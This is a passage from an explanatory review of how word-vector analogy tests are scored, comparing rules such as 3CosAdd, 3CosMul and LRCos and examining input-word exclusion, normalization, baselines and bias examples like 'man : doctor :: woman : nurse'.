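On the Google set, switching from addition to multiplication raises accuracy by 4 points for the neural vectors and 23 for the sparse ones. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, later compared the two rules on four kinds of vectors, and multiplication scored higher on all four. With the simplest settings, the sparse vectors rose from 49.1% to 65.0% on the Google set, while the three dense kinds (lists of a few hundred numbers from word2vec, GloVe and compressed count tables) gained between two and five points.

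The rule also affects which vectors score higher. On the Google set, the neural vectors lead by almost 18 points with 3CosAdd, but the sparse vectors lead slightly with 3CosMul. Levy and Goldberg concluded that neural training preserves regularities already present in the word counts. Someone who used only 3CosAdd might instead conclude that neural training discovers regularities that counting misses.

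Whether addition or multiplication scores better depends on the mix of questions. On BATS, Rogers and colleagues found a smaller advantage for multiplication than others had found on the Google set. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, found no advantage on BATS for the classic vectors. Overall, GloVe got 34.8% with addition and 34.5% with multiplication, and word2vec got 32.3% and 31.0%. For word2vec, multiplication raised accuracy on inflection from 77.5% to 80.4%, but lowered it on world knowledge from 13.7% to 9.2% and on word meaning from 6.2% to 1.4%.

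Multiplication also does not stop the program from repeating the same wrong answers. With 3CosMul and neural vectors, Levy and Goldberg got *Fresno* as a wrong answer 82 times in the category of cities and states, apparently because *Fresno* is close to a typical place name. Wrong answers that occurred ten or more times within one relation made up 39% of the errors with neural vectors and 49% with sparse ones. A generic place name can score well when similarities are combined without being related to b in the required way.

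### Direction without distance

PairDirection gets only 14.5% of the Google questions right with the neural vectors, even though it should be the ideal test of the claim about directions. It does poorly because it ignores distance. In the made-up example from the first section, the offset from *man* to *woman* is (2, 0), and the offset from *king* to *queen* is (1, −1). The offset from *king* to *apple* is (5, −5), which has the same direction as the offset to *queen* but is five times as long. PairDirection therefore gives *apple* and *queen* the same score, 0.707, whereas 3CosAdd clearly distinguished them.

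Levy and Goldberg explain that in a real vocabulary, the rule is likely to find words that are feminine but not royal. Their vocabulary had almost 190,000 words, so there were many chances for some distant word to lie in a slightly better direction than *queen*.

SemEval removes most of these distractions. It covers 79 relations of meaning, such as that between a person and the object that goes with their role. For each relation, the program receives a few typical pairs, such as *king : crown* and *police : badge*, and ranks several dozen others by how well they fit. It rates *wife : ring* by scoring it as an analogy with each typical pair and averaging the scores. Every candidate pair already consists of related words, which usually have vectors fairly close together, so nearness does little to separate good candidates from bad ones and direction becomes more useful. With the neural vectors,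 PairDirection gets 44.8%, compared with 38.5% for 3CosAdd. The sparse vectors show almost the same gain.

A high score under this rule is better evidence for the directional claim than a high 3CosAdd score on the Google set, because the rule measures only direction. The evidence is still limited, because the candidate pairs for each relation are all supposed to be examples of it, and the task is to rank them by how typical they are. A program could do this fairly well without being able to tell one relation from another, or a correct pair from a mismatched one.

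The failure on the open vocabulary is limited evidence too. For about 85% of the Google questions, the offset to at least one other word was better aligned with a* − a than the offset to b* was. But the offset to b* might still be much better aligned than the offset to an ordinary word. Fournier and colleagues object that whether b* ranks first in a whole vocabulary doesn't show how similar two offsets must be for the similarity to be meaningful.

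### Vectors of equal length

The identity with three similarities holds only if all the vectors have length 1, and training doesn't produce such vectors. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, measured the published GloVe vectors and found average lengths between 4 and 5, with some variation from word to word. Programs normally divide each vector by its own length before the test, which is called normalizing. Without this step, 3CosAdd ranks candidates by

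|b| cos(x, b) − |a| cos(x, a) + |a*| cos(x, a*)

so that the longest vector in the question has the most influence on the answer.

Normalizing also changes the offsets. In the made-up example, the offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are 45 degrees apart before normalizing and 16 degrees apart after all four vectors are shortened to length 1. In general, vectors that form a parallelogram before normalizing will not form one afterward, and vice versa. A claim that a relation has a constant offset is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the vectors are normalized.

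Schluter ran the standard tests on GloVe vectors of three sizes, with and without normalizing:

| Numbers per vector | Google, normalized (%) | Google, original lengths (%) | MSR, normalized (%) | MSR, original lengths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.24 | 20.58 | 35.56 | 10.01 |
| 100 | 63.19 | 49.92 | 55.09 | 35.58 |
| 300 | 71.85 | 65.32 | 61.64 | 51.58 |

Scores on SemEval, measured as a correlation with the correct ranking, changed by less than one point. Schluter concludes that normalizing distorts the vectors and that much of the apparent success on analogies comes from forcing all the word vectors onto a sphere. Levy and colleagues had seen a similar effect. In preliminary trials, they compared four ways of normalizing, including none, and dividing each word's vector by its length consistently worked best.

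The results support the strong version of Schluter's conclusion only for small vectors. When the vectors keep their original lengths, the Google score loses more than half its value with 50 numbers per word, but keeps nine tenths of it with 300, the size most people use. Ignoring length is also reasonable, because length partly reflects how common a word is, and a claim about directions doesn't have to cover lengths. However, the objection does apply to the claim that training itself produced the parallelogram, because if the offsets become parallel only after normalizing, the pattern is a property of the normalized vectors.

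### Learning from many pairs

3CosAdd, 3CosMul and PairDirection all infer the relation from a single example pair, which can easily be misleading. *Queen* is also the name of a band, so the difference between the vectors for *king* and *queen* partly reflects rock music. Rogers and colleagues list ten attempts to get from *marry* to *remarry* using different verbs with the same prefix. The pair *apply : reapply* gave the right answer. *Acquire : reacquire* gave *fiancée*, *tell : retell* gave *betrothed*, and most of the others gave *marries* or *marrying*. Since *marry* and *remarry* were the same distance apart every time, the different answers must come from the offsets of the example pairs.

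Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tried two ways of using many example pairs at once. 3CosAvg replaces the offset from a single pair with the average offset over all the pairs. LRCos uses no offset and replaces the question "What is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" with "Which word belongs to the same class as Tokyo and is closest to France?"

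To answer it, the program first trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to recognize the target class. The positive examples are the second words of the known pairs, such as *Tokyo* and *Beijing*. The negative examples are the first words, such as *Japan* and *China*, plus some random words. The pair in the current question is never among the training examples. For every word x, the classifier estimates the probability that x belongs to the class, and the program then computes

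LRCos score of x = P(x belongs to the target class) × cos(x, b)

The table gives Drozd and colleagues' BATS results for skip-gram vectors. The averages were calculated for this report, and every type counts equally because each has ten relations.

| Type of relation | PairDirection (%) | 3CosAdd (%) | 3CosAvg (%) | LRCos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 14.9 | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| Derivation | 0.8 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
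| Word meaning | 0.8 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Facts about the world | 12.4 | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Average | 7.2 | 27.0 | 32.3 | 48.0 |

The most striking change is in derivation, where accuracy quadruples. LRCos uses the same skip-gram vectors as 3CosAdd, so the vectors clearly contain information about prefixes and suffixes that the 3CosAdd scores barely reflect.

LRCos gains 21 points on average over 3CosAdd, and most of that improvement on these vectors comes from abandoning the offset, not from the extra examples. LRCos uses 48 example pairs where 3CosAdd uses one, but 3CosAvg uses the same 48 pairs and gains only 5 points. Drozd and colleagues also tried training a classifier directly on the offsets, without success.

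With other vectors the pattern is less clear. On facts about the world, GloVe does better with 3CosAvg (44.8%) than with LRCos (40.6%). On the Google set, LRCos raises the accuracy of count-based vectors from 58.1% to 74.6% but lowers that of GloVe from 79.6% to 73.7%. GloVe's drop depends on how the scores are averaged, since its macro-average rises from 67.8% to 70.9%.

Scores for newer vectors depend even more on the scoring rule. Mahajan and colleagues tested OpenAI's embedding model ada-002 and the much smaller sentence encoder SBERT on BATS, feeding each model single words. Ada-002 led 41.2% to 24.3% with 3CosAdd, but SBERT led 48.7% to 37.5% with LRCos. An analogy score reported without its scoring rule therefore can't show which model represents relations better.

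LRCos needs a coherent target class, such as words that end in *-ness*, and some relations don't have one. The second words of synonym pairs such as *scream : cry*, *car : automobile* and *loyal : faithful*, for example, have nothing in common. On verbs and their third-person forms, 3CosAdd often returns another form of a word in the question, while LRCos tends to return the right form of the wrong verb, such as *realizes* for *ask : asks :: happen : ?*. LRCos also does best when b* is close to b, because its score includes cos(x, b). Rogers and colleagues found this pattern for all three rules they compared.

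### From accuracy to geometry

The results for derivation confirm that vectors can encode a relation even when the 3CosAdd score is low. Drozd and colleagues therefore question whether 3CosAdd is a valid benchmark. They also consider the defence that vectors might be called good when simple methods work on them, and that a learned method might ignore noise too well to reveal differences between sets of vectors.

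A gain over 3CosAdd is, if anything, weak evidence against constant offsets. If every pair in a relation had exactly the same offset, b + a* − a would equal b*. Their cosine would be 1, the maximum, so 3CosAdd would get every question right unless another word's vector pointed in the same direction. So when 3CosMul or LRCos gets a question right that 3CosAdd gets wrong, the four words don't form an exact parallelogram. But few people would claim that they do, and the gain doesn't measure how far the offsets are from parallel.

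The better rules don't support the parallelogram either. 3CosMul never computes a landing point, so it can succeed when b + a* − a is far from b*. LRCos does find a direction, because logistic regression separates the target class from other words by how far their vectors extend in one direction. But for capitals, this direction distinguishes capital cities from other words, not one country's capital from another's, so LRCos relies on nearness to *France* to choose *Paris* over *Berlin*. LRCos could therefore score perfectly even if the offsets from countries to capitals varied considerably from pair to pair.

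## Excluding the question's own words from the answers

In the Google News vectors, the word nearest to *king* + *woman* − *man* is *king*. The test's answer is *queen* because the standard procedure excludes a, a* and b as possible answers. Almost all of the open-vocabulary scores in the previous sections were computed with this practice, called input-word exclusion, and many of them drop sharply without it.

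Mikolov and colleagues note in a parenthesis that they discard the question's words during the search. The introduction to the same paper gives the king and queen example without this qualification. The word2vec software and gensim, a popular programming library for word vectors, both exclude the question's words by default. Later papers mention the practice too. But Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot, who examined it in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, believe that many researchers in the field don't know about it, and they took the reactions to a first version of their paper as confirmation.

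The unrestricted test, which some papers call "honest", is the same test with every word allowed as an answer.

### Scores without the exclusion

Linzen ran the Google questions with and without the exclusion, using skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. Without the exclusion, the nearest word to b + a* − a was b in 93% of cases, a* in 5%, and never a. All other words together made up the remaining 2%, so accuracy can't have been much above 2%. With the exclusion, Linzen's three sets of vectors scored between 53% and 60%.

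The published GloVe vectors do better than this, but they still lose a large part of their score. Schluter got these results with normalized vectors:

| Numbers per vector | Google, standard (%) | Google, unrestricted (%) | MSR, standard (%) | MSR, unrestricted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.24 | 30.43 | 35.56 | 20.36 |
| 100 | 63.19 | 33.47 | 55.09 | 24.87 |
| 300 | 71.85 | 19.42 | 61.64 | 11.85 |

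Larger vectors score higher on the standard test, but on the unrestricted test the middle of the three sizes scores highest and the largest scores lowest. Normalizing the vectors with 300 numbers raises their standard Google score, as the previous section showed, but lowers their unrestricted score from 25.94% to 19.42%. The SemEval scores are the same with or without the exclusion, because that test only involves ranking given pairs.

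*Fair is Better than Sensational* reports that the macro-average for word2vec's Google News vectors on the Google set falls from 71% to 21% when the question's own words are allowed as answers. The paper's first version also gives scores for each category. Accuracy on nationality adjectives, such as *Switzerland : Swiss*, drops from 89.93% to 73.80%, while accuracy on plural nouns drops from 86.04% to 4.73%. The two categories have similar scores on the standard test, so it doesn't show this difference.

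The size of the fall also depends on the scoring rule. Rogers and colleagues compared three rules on BATS with GloVe vectors:

| Rule | Standard (%) | Unrestricted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | 26.1 | 6.0 |
| 3CosMul | 26.7 | 15.0 |
| LRCos | 44.3 | 44.7 |

The formulas suggest why. The similarity of b to itself is 1, the highest possible value, and this term easily outweighs the other two in the 3CosAdd sum. Multiplying the terms instead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. LRCos avoids it because its classifier learns to reject words like b. For example, *France* is as similar to itself as a word can be, but the classifier gives it a low probability of being a capital city.

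Fournier and colleagues ran 3CosAdd on BATS with six sets of vectors. Two of the sets, dict2vec and Numberbatch, draw on dictionaries or knowledge databases as well as ordinary text. The BERT and GPT-2 sets contain the fixed vectors that these language models assign to words before processing context.

| Vectors | Inflection, standard (%) | Inflection, unrestricted (%) | Facts about the world, standard (%) | Facts about the world, unrestricted (%) |
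|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| GloVe | 64.5 | 22.4 | 28.1 | 12.2 |
| dict2vec | 50.3 | 0.1 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0 | 22.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-2 | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The exclusion can change which vectors look best. Under the standard exclusion, word2vec scores best on inflection and Numberbatch second worst. Without it, Numberbatch comes first, just ahead of GloVe, and scores more than twice as high as word2vec. Some scores for facts about the world also rise when the program may answer with the question's own words, which is due to the questions themselves.

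### Short offsets or badly aligned ones

The first of two explanations for why the program keeps returning b is that the offset, a* − a, is too short to move the result far from b. Schluter found that when a wrong answer was a word from the question, it was b 99% of the time. Schluter concluded that a and a* are often so close together that a* − a is near zero, which leaves b + a* − a near b.

When Rogers and colleagues ran an unrestricted test on BATS, b was again the most likely answer, although a* also turned up in some derivation questions and questions about the world. They similarly concluded that adding the offset typically has a very small effect on b. They suggested that subtracting the singular from the plural gives a "nearly-null vector".

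Fournier and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that if the offset from b to b* is long enough to get from one word to the other, the offset from a to a* should be too, because offsets have similar lengths. This is especially clear in BATS, where every pair is the example in some questions and the pair to complete in others. They also compared the lengths directly and found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors.

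Figures from Rogers and colleagues point the same way. They used normalized vectors, for which the length of an offset follows from the within-pair similarity:

|b* − b| = √(2 − 2 cos(b, b*))

If the cosine between b and b* is 0.5, the offset has length 1, the same as a word vector, and a lower cosine means a longer offset. In their tables, the cosine is below 0.5 for about 62% of BATS questions with GloVe and 52% with word2vec. It is above 0.8, which corresponds to an offset shorter than 0.63, for only about 3% and 2%. (The lengths are this reference's own calculation.) Some plurals may be among these close pairs, but most offsets in BATS are far from zero.

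The word b can still be the nearest word after such a long step. Suppose that the offset has length 1 and is at right angles to b. The landing point is then 45 degrees away from b. But b remains the nearest word unless some other word lies within 45 degrees of the landing point, and word vectors are spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the offset takes b in a direction far from every word in the vocabulary. Schluter's figure of 99% fits this account as well as it fits the one in which the offset is tiny, because the program returns b in either case.

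The disagreement affects what researchers should do next. If offsets were nearly zero, there would be little point in studying them, and the standard scores would mostly measure how close related words are. Offsets that are long but imperfectly aligned may still share a direction, which researchers can look for without the analogy test. Rogers and colleagues are right that adding the offset to b rarely leads the program to another word, but the evidence on length favours Fournier and colleagues' explanation of why.

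### How parallel the offsets need to be

In the unrestricted test, b* has to beat b. The identity from the previous section shows when it does. For vectors of length 1, the two candidates are ranked by

score of b = 1 − cos(b, a) + cos(b, a*)

score of b* = cos(b*, b) − cos(b*, a) + cos(b*, a*)

Subtracting the first from the second and collecting the terms gives

score of b* − score of b = (a* − a) · (b* − b) − (1 − cos(b, b*))

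So b* is the top answer only if the dot product of the two offsets is greater than 1 − cos(b, b*), the cosine distance between b and b*. Fournier and colleagues derive this condition and find that, on average, the dot product is too small.

A further assumption turns it into a condition on the angle alone. This is a simplification made for this reference, and Fournier and colleagues don't state it in this form. Suppose that the two offsets have the same length L, and call the angle between them θ. Their dot product is then L² cos θ. The formula for the length of an offset gives 1 − cos(b, b*) = L²/2. The condition becomes L² cos θ > L²/2, or

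cos θ > 1/2

The angle between the offsets has to be less than 60 degrees.

This is like walking from b towards b*. A step of the right length in the right direction ends at b*. A step of the same length at an angle θ to that direction covers only a fraction cos θ of the distance and also moves sideways. It ends nearer to b* than to b only if it covers more than half the distance.

The condition assumes that all the word vectors have length 1 and that the offsets are equally long. The first assumption holds whenever a program normalizes the vectors, but the second is only roughly true. For offsets of different lengths, the threshold is |b* − b| / (2 |a* − a|) instead of 1/2. If the example pair has a cosine of 0.7 and the pair to complete has a cosine of 0.2, the example offset is shorter and the threshold rises to 0.82. Swapping the pairs lowers it to 0.31. An unusually short example offset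 can therefore cause an individual failure, but it can't explain why nearly all the questions in a relation fail, since the same pairs appear in both roles.

In this made-up example, all vectors have length 1. Let *debug* be (0, 0, 1), *scream* (1, 0, 0) and *screaming* (0.6, 0.8, 0). The table compares two possible vectors for *debugging*. In both cases, the offset from *debug* to *debugging* has length 0.894, the same as the offset from *scream* to *screaming*.

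| | *debugging* at (0, 0.8, 0.6) | *debugging* at (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the offsets | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Landing point | (1, 0.8, −0.4) | (1.48, 0.64, −0.4) |
| Its cosine with *scream* | 0.745 | 0.891 |
| Its cosine with *screaming* | 0.924 | 0.843 |
| Unrestricted answer | *screaming* | *scream* |
| Standard answer | *screaming* | *screaming* |

Without the exclusion, the program still gets the right answer with the first vector, where the offsets are 37 degrees apart, but it returns *scream* with the second, where they are 66 degrees apart. The standard test counts both cases as correct, provided that no other word in the vocabulary is closer to the landing point.

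For an unrestricted answer to be correct, b* has to score higher than b, but also higher than a, a* and every other word. A correct unrestricted answer is therefore much better evidence of parallel offsets than a correct standard answer. The unrestricted accuracy of 73.80% on nationality adjectives suggests that many of the offsets in that category are within about 60 degrees of each other. The unrestricted accuracy of 4.73% on plural nouns suggests that few are, even though accuracy on the standard test is 86.04%.

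We learn less from a failure on the unrestricted test. Two random directions in a space of 300 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, so a cosine of 0.4 between two offsets would be far above chance, but it would usually be too low for the correct word to score higher than b. The same is true of the average that Fournier and colleagues measured for word2vec's inflections, which was about 0.3. Schluter argues that vectors that did well on analogies wouldn't need the exclusion. This is true if doing well means that the arithmetic reaches the right word by itself, but it doesn't settle how similar offsets must be to encode a regularity, which is the question Fournier and colleagues raise.

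The condition also suggests a possible reason for Schluter's odd result with larger vectors. Extra dimensions can encode more of what is peculiar to each pair, such as the rock band Queen in the offset from *king* to *queen*. That would lower the cosines between offsets and make b* less likely to score higher than b. The same detail could help separate b* from all the other words, which would raise the standard score. Schluter did not test this explanation.

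### Right answers that the exclusion forbids

The exclusion can also make a program fail. Rogers and colleagues give the example of colours. From *blood : red*, a program can try to find the colour of snow. But in

snow : white :: sugar : white

the right answer is a*, and the standard test rules it out in advance. In BATS, this happens with the colours of things, the languages of countries, and the young and the shelters of animals.

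Excluding the question's own words causes a sudden drop in accuracy when a* and b* are very similar. With GloVe, accuracy generally rises with the similarity between a* and b*, and it is 60.4% when their cosine is between 0.7 and 0.8. But it is 10.0% when the cosine is above 0.9, a range that includes all the questions where a* and b* are the same word. These questions make up 0.6% of BATS, or roughly 600.

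*Fair is Better than Sensational* adds other kinds of cases in which the correct answer is one of the question's own words. Word vectors don't distinguish between words with the same spelling, so the past tense of *split* has the same vector as the present, and Singapore the country has the same vector as Singapore the city. Different animals also belong to the same category, as in *cat : animal :: dog : animal*. In *silver : gold :: bronze : silver*, the answer is the first word of the question.

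This is probably why word2vec's score for facts about the world rises from 19.8% to 20.3% without the exclusion. When the right answer is not one of the question's own three words, allowing those words as answers can turn a correct answer into a wrong one but never the reverse. Assuming that nothing else about the test has changed, a score can therefore rise only through questions whose right answer is one of the three words. The gains on such questions slightly outweigh the losses on the others for word2vec, but not for GloVe, whose score falls from 28.1% to 12.2%.

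The gains may not be evidence that the vectors encode the relation, because a program that often returns a* whatever the relation is will get *sugar : white* right some of the time. The unrestricted score is a stricter test of the arithmetic on most questions, but it can be too lenient on these. A better test would forbid the question's words only when they are wrong, or leave these questions out and report both scores for the rest.

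### The case for the exclusion

Linzen argues that programming a rule to exclude the question's own words makes the program's success harder to interpret as evidence about the geometry of the vectors. People also exclude these words. Someone who hears "man is to woman as king is to what?" understands that *king* isn't the answer, and Linzen accepts in a footnote that anyone with a reasonable grasp of the task would probably rule out all three words. But a person does this by using knowledge of how analogy questions work, while the program relies on knowledge supplied by the programmer, even though its success is credited to the vectors.

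Whether the exclusion is justified depends on what the score is for. It is a sensible rule if the purpose is to find the missing word. But if the score is supposed to show that adding a* − a to b leads to b*, the method should find b* without having to exclude b.

A second point in favour of the exclusion is that it removes only three candidates, so b* still has to rank above every other word in a large vocabulary. Without the exclusion, the question's own words mostly push the right answer down by a place or two. In Rogers and colleagues' results for GloVe on inflection, 3CosAdd without the exclusion puts b* first in only 10.5% of questions, but among the top three in 72.2%. With the exclusion, the top-three figure is 79.5%.

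This is a good reason to think that the standard score measures something real about the vectors, though not necessarily offsets. A word can rank second to b just by being one of b's nearest neighbours, whatever the example pair is.

### Doctors, nurses and programmers

Excluding the question's words distorts the results most when one of them would be a good answer. The best-known examples are about gender. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the Google News vectors contain gender stereotypes. The analogy in its title and "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" both became standard illustrations of bias in word vectors.

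Women can be doctors, so the unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" is arguably *doctor*. A program that excludes the question's words can't give this answer, however free of bias its vectors are. *Fair is Better than Sensational* lists what 3CosAdd returns for three such questions:

| Question | Standard answer | Unrestricted answer |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
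| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

3CosMul gives the same answers. The question with *he* and *she* gives *nurse*, while the one with *man* and *woman* gives *gynecologist*. The wording of the occupation also matters. According to the first version of *Fair is Better than Sensational*, *homemaker* ranks only 165th if the question uses *programmer* instead of *computer programmer*.

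Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call vectors biased for failing to return a word that the software forbids. They are right about these examples, but the unrestricted answers don't show that the vectors are unbiased. Without the restriction, the same program returns *king* when the right answer is *queen*, so it may return *doctor* only because it tends to repeat a word from the question. Neither version of the test can settle whether the vectors associate doctors with men.

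Nissim and colleagues also point out that the title's analogy comes from 3CosAdd, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues designed a different method for their own analysis. It starts from a single pair, *she* and *he*, and searches for pairs of words x and y whose offset has a similar direction:

score of (x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

For vectors of length 1, the threshold means that the cosine between x and y must be at least 0.5, so the two words have to be fairly closely related. Nobody has to choose a word like *doctor* in advance. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 pairs this way and showed each one to ten crowd workers in the United States. At least five workers judged 72 of the pairs, such as *queen* and *king*, to be appropriate to gender, and at least five saw a stereotype in 29 pairs, such as *sewing* and *carpentry* or *nurse* and *surgeon*.

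Nissim and colleagues consider this method much less open to subjective choices, because the person searching supplies only two words. But it can't pair a word with itself either. If x and y are both *doctor*, their offset is zero and the pair scores 0. The results also depend on the threshold and the size of the vocabulary. To show this, Nissim and colleagues fixed one word as *doctor* and searched for its partner, starting from the pair *man* and *woman*. With the 50,000 most frequent words, the answer was *doctors* at a threshold of 0.8, *nurse* at 0.9, *midwife* at the original value of 1, and *woman* at 1.2. With 100,000 words, it was *gynecologist* at every threshold. *Gynecologist* is the 51,839th most frequent word, so the original limit of 50,000 had just excluded it.

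People who look for bias can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined the three versions of a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and others on racial and religious bias. In five of the six examples in the second version, a word from the question would have ranked above the reported answer if it had not been excluded. The first version reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but Manzini and his colleagues had accidentally asked the question the wrong way round. The program had produced *police* for "caucasian is to criminal as black is to what?" A single striking example is weak evidence of bias if a search can turn one up even when the question is backwards.

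Nissim and colleagues stress that the vectors still contain human biases, and there is better evidence of stereotypes in them than the analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how far each occupation lies along the direction from *he* to *she*, which requires no search for an answer and so excludes no words. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* at the male end. The positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are. GloVe vectors trained on different text put the occupations in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two sets.

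## How much nearest neighbours explain without the offset

With b excluded, the highest-ranked remaining word is often b's nearest neighbour, and for many relations that neighbour is the correct answer, b*, as with *banana* and *bananas*. A no-offset baseline shows how much of an analogy score comes from nearness alone.

### Answering without the example pair

Linzen compared 3CosAdd with three simpler rules. All of them exclude a, a* and b as answers.

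Nearest neighbour: answer = the word x with the highest cos(x, b)

Ignoring a: answer = the word x with the highest cos(x, b + a*)

Opposite direction: answer = the word x with the highest cos(x, b − (a* − a))

For vectors of length 1, all four rules combine the same three similarities:

| Rule | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a) |
| Ignoring a | cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) |
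| Nearest neighbour | cos(x, b) |
| Opposite direction | cos(x, b) − cos(x, a*) + cos(x, a) |

The last rule uses the offset, but with the wrong sign. If a relation has a constant direction, this rule moves away from b*. It can succeed only when b* is so much closer to b than other words are that b* is still the nearest word after a step in the wrong direction.

Linzen tested the rules on the Google set with three sets of skip-gram vectors. The vectors were trained on the same text and differed only in the window, the number of words on either side that count as neighbours in training. Linzen reports the 3CosAdd scores and the gains, and the baseline scores below are the 3CosAdd scores minus the gains.

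| Window | 3CosAdd (%) | Ignoring a (%) | Nearest neighbour (%) | Gain of 3CosAdd over nearest neighbour (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53 | 12 | 11 | 42 |
| 5 words | 60 | 31 | 24 | 36 |
| 10 words | 58 | 32 | 25 | 33 |

With the five-word window, the nearest neighbour alone is correct for about 24% of the questions and 3CosAdd for 60%, so at least 36% of the questions need the example pair. Most of this gain comes from subtracting a, since adding a* without subtracting a raises accuracy only from 24% to 31%. This is evidence that the difference between a* and a carries information about the relation.

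The vectors trained with a two-word window have the lowest 3CosAdd accuracy but gain the most from the offset. Someone choosing by accuracy would reject them, although by Linzen's measure they provide the most evidence for consistent offsets. On nationalities and common capitals, for example, the three sets of vectors score about the same, but leaving out *a* still gives much more of that score with the ten-word window than with the two-word window.

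The results vary even more across categories than across window sizes. On plural nouns, with the five-word window, the nearest neighbour alone gets 70%, and Rogers and colleagues put the improvement from 3CosAdd at only about 10 points. Reversing the offset still gets 45%. A high score on plurals is therefore mostly evidence that singulars and plurals have similar vectors. The baselines do poorly on superlatives such as *bad : worst*, so a high score there is much better evidence about offsets.

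The gain over a baseline doesn't measure how parallel the offsets are. When the nearest neighbour is already correct, 3CosAdd gets the question right whether or not the offsets are parallel. Plurals could have very regular offsets, and this test would not show it.

Mahajan and colleagues included a nearest-neighbour baseline in their BATS experiments. Their description does not make clear which word the baseline starts from, but its high scores on inflection would be hard to explain if that word were not b. Each cell below lists the baseline first and 3CosAdd second.

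| Type of relation | word2vec (%) | GloVe (%) | ada-002 (%) | LLaMA 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 39.4 / 77.5 | 32.4 / 72.0 | 27.6 / 76.1 | 10.0 / 7.9 |
| Derivation | 19.6 / 31.9 | 12.4 / 35.1 | 13.4 / 67.7 | 11.2 / 9.9 |
| Facts about the world | 6.8 / 13.7 | 13.2 / 26.2 | 3.8 / 11.5 | 1.8 / 1.1 |
| Word meaning | 6.6 / 6.2 | 6.2 / 6.0 | 9.0 / 9.7 | 1.6 / 0.9 |

The offset roughly doubles word2vec's accuracy on inflection but does not improve it on word meaning. The LLaMA 3 vectors come from the last layer of a large language model that received one word at a time. With these vectors, the baseline beats 3CosAdd on all four types, as it also does for two other language models, Mistral and OLMo. Adding the offset lowered LLaMA 3's score on inflection to 7.9%, which could be mistaken for weak evidence of an offset if the baseline were not reported.

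### Running the questions backwards

A constant offset should work equally well in both directions. If adding a* − a to b gives b*, then subtracting it from b* gives b. Linzen therefore reversed every question, so that *Athens : Greece :: Baghdad : ?* became *Greece : Athens :: Iraq : ?*. Accuracy fell in most categories, by 11 points on average. It fell from 69% to 17% on US cities and from 90% to 53% on common capitals.

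Reversing a question changes the sign of both offsets, so they stay as parallel as before, and the cosine between b and b* stays the same too. Reversal changes only which words the answer must outrank. *Iraq* may well be one of the closest words to *Baghdad*, while the closest words to *Iraq* are mostly other countries. The nearest-neighbour baseline supports this explanation, because the categories in which it lost accuracy were largely the ones in which 3CosAdd did. The two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.72, but with only 14 categories, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

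US cities have an additional problem when the question is reversed, because several cities in the test share a state. *Fresno* has one correct answer, but *California* could be paired with several cities, and the reversed question doesn't indicate which one is correct. With a given example pair, the program returns the same city every time it is given *California*, so it can be right about only one of them. This ambiguity causes the asymmetry. Linzen suggests that the fall comes from the unequal offsets between a state and its cities, but those would hurt both directions.

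As a rough estimate, if the test's 68 cities were spread over 30 states, even perfect vectors would get at most about 30/68, or 44%, of the reversed questions right. A score of 69% reduced in the same proportion would become 30%. On these assumptions, shared states would explain about three quarters of the fall to 17%. They explain none of the 37-point fall on common capitals, where countries and capitals match one to one.

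Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, found that human judgments of analogies are not symmetrical either. People rate the similarity of two relations differently depending on the order of comparison. This is a separate problem for predicting human judgments from the geometry of vectors. It doesn't explain the results of the reversal test, because the cosine between two offsets is the same in either order.

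The reversal test shows that 3CosAdd accuracy depends heavily on something other than the offsets. It doesn't show that the offsets are inconsistent, because accuracy could drop just as much with fairly parallel offsets if one class of words had more close neighbours.

### What the score of the right answer consists of

Fournier and colleagues split the score of b* into the within-pair similarity (the cosine between b and b*), the match between the two offsets, and a constant that is the same for every candidate.

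The previous section used made-up vectors for *debug* (0, 0, 1), *debugging* (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), *scream* (1, 0, 0) and *screaming* (0.6, 0.8, 0). With these vectors, within-pair similarity contributes 0.6 to the score of *screaming*, the match between the offsets contributes 0.32, and the constant term contributes 0.48.

Within-pair similarity was also the largest term in Fournier and colleagues' averages for BATS. But a term's effect on the answer depends on how much it differs between candidates. If every word in the vocabulary had a cosine of 0.6 with *scream*, within-pair similarity would be large but useless for choosing among them. In word2vec, two random words usually have a low cosine, so a high within-pair similarity puts b* ahead of most of the vocabulary. The offset then has to distinguish b* from b's other close neighbours. Mahajan and colleagues found that even random words tend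 to have high cosines in ada-002, LLaMA and OpenELM, so a large within-pair term would do much less to separate b* from other words in those models.

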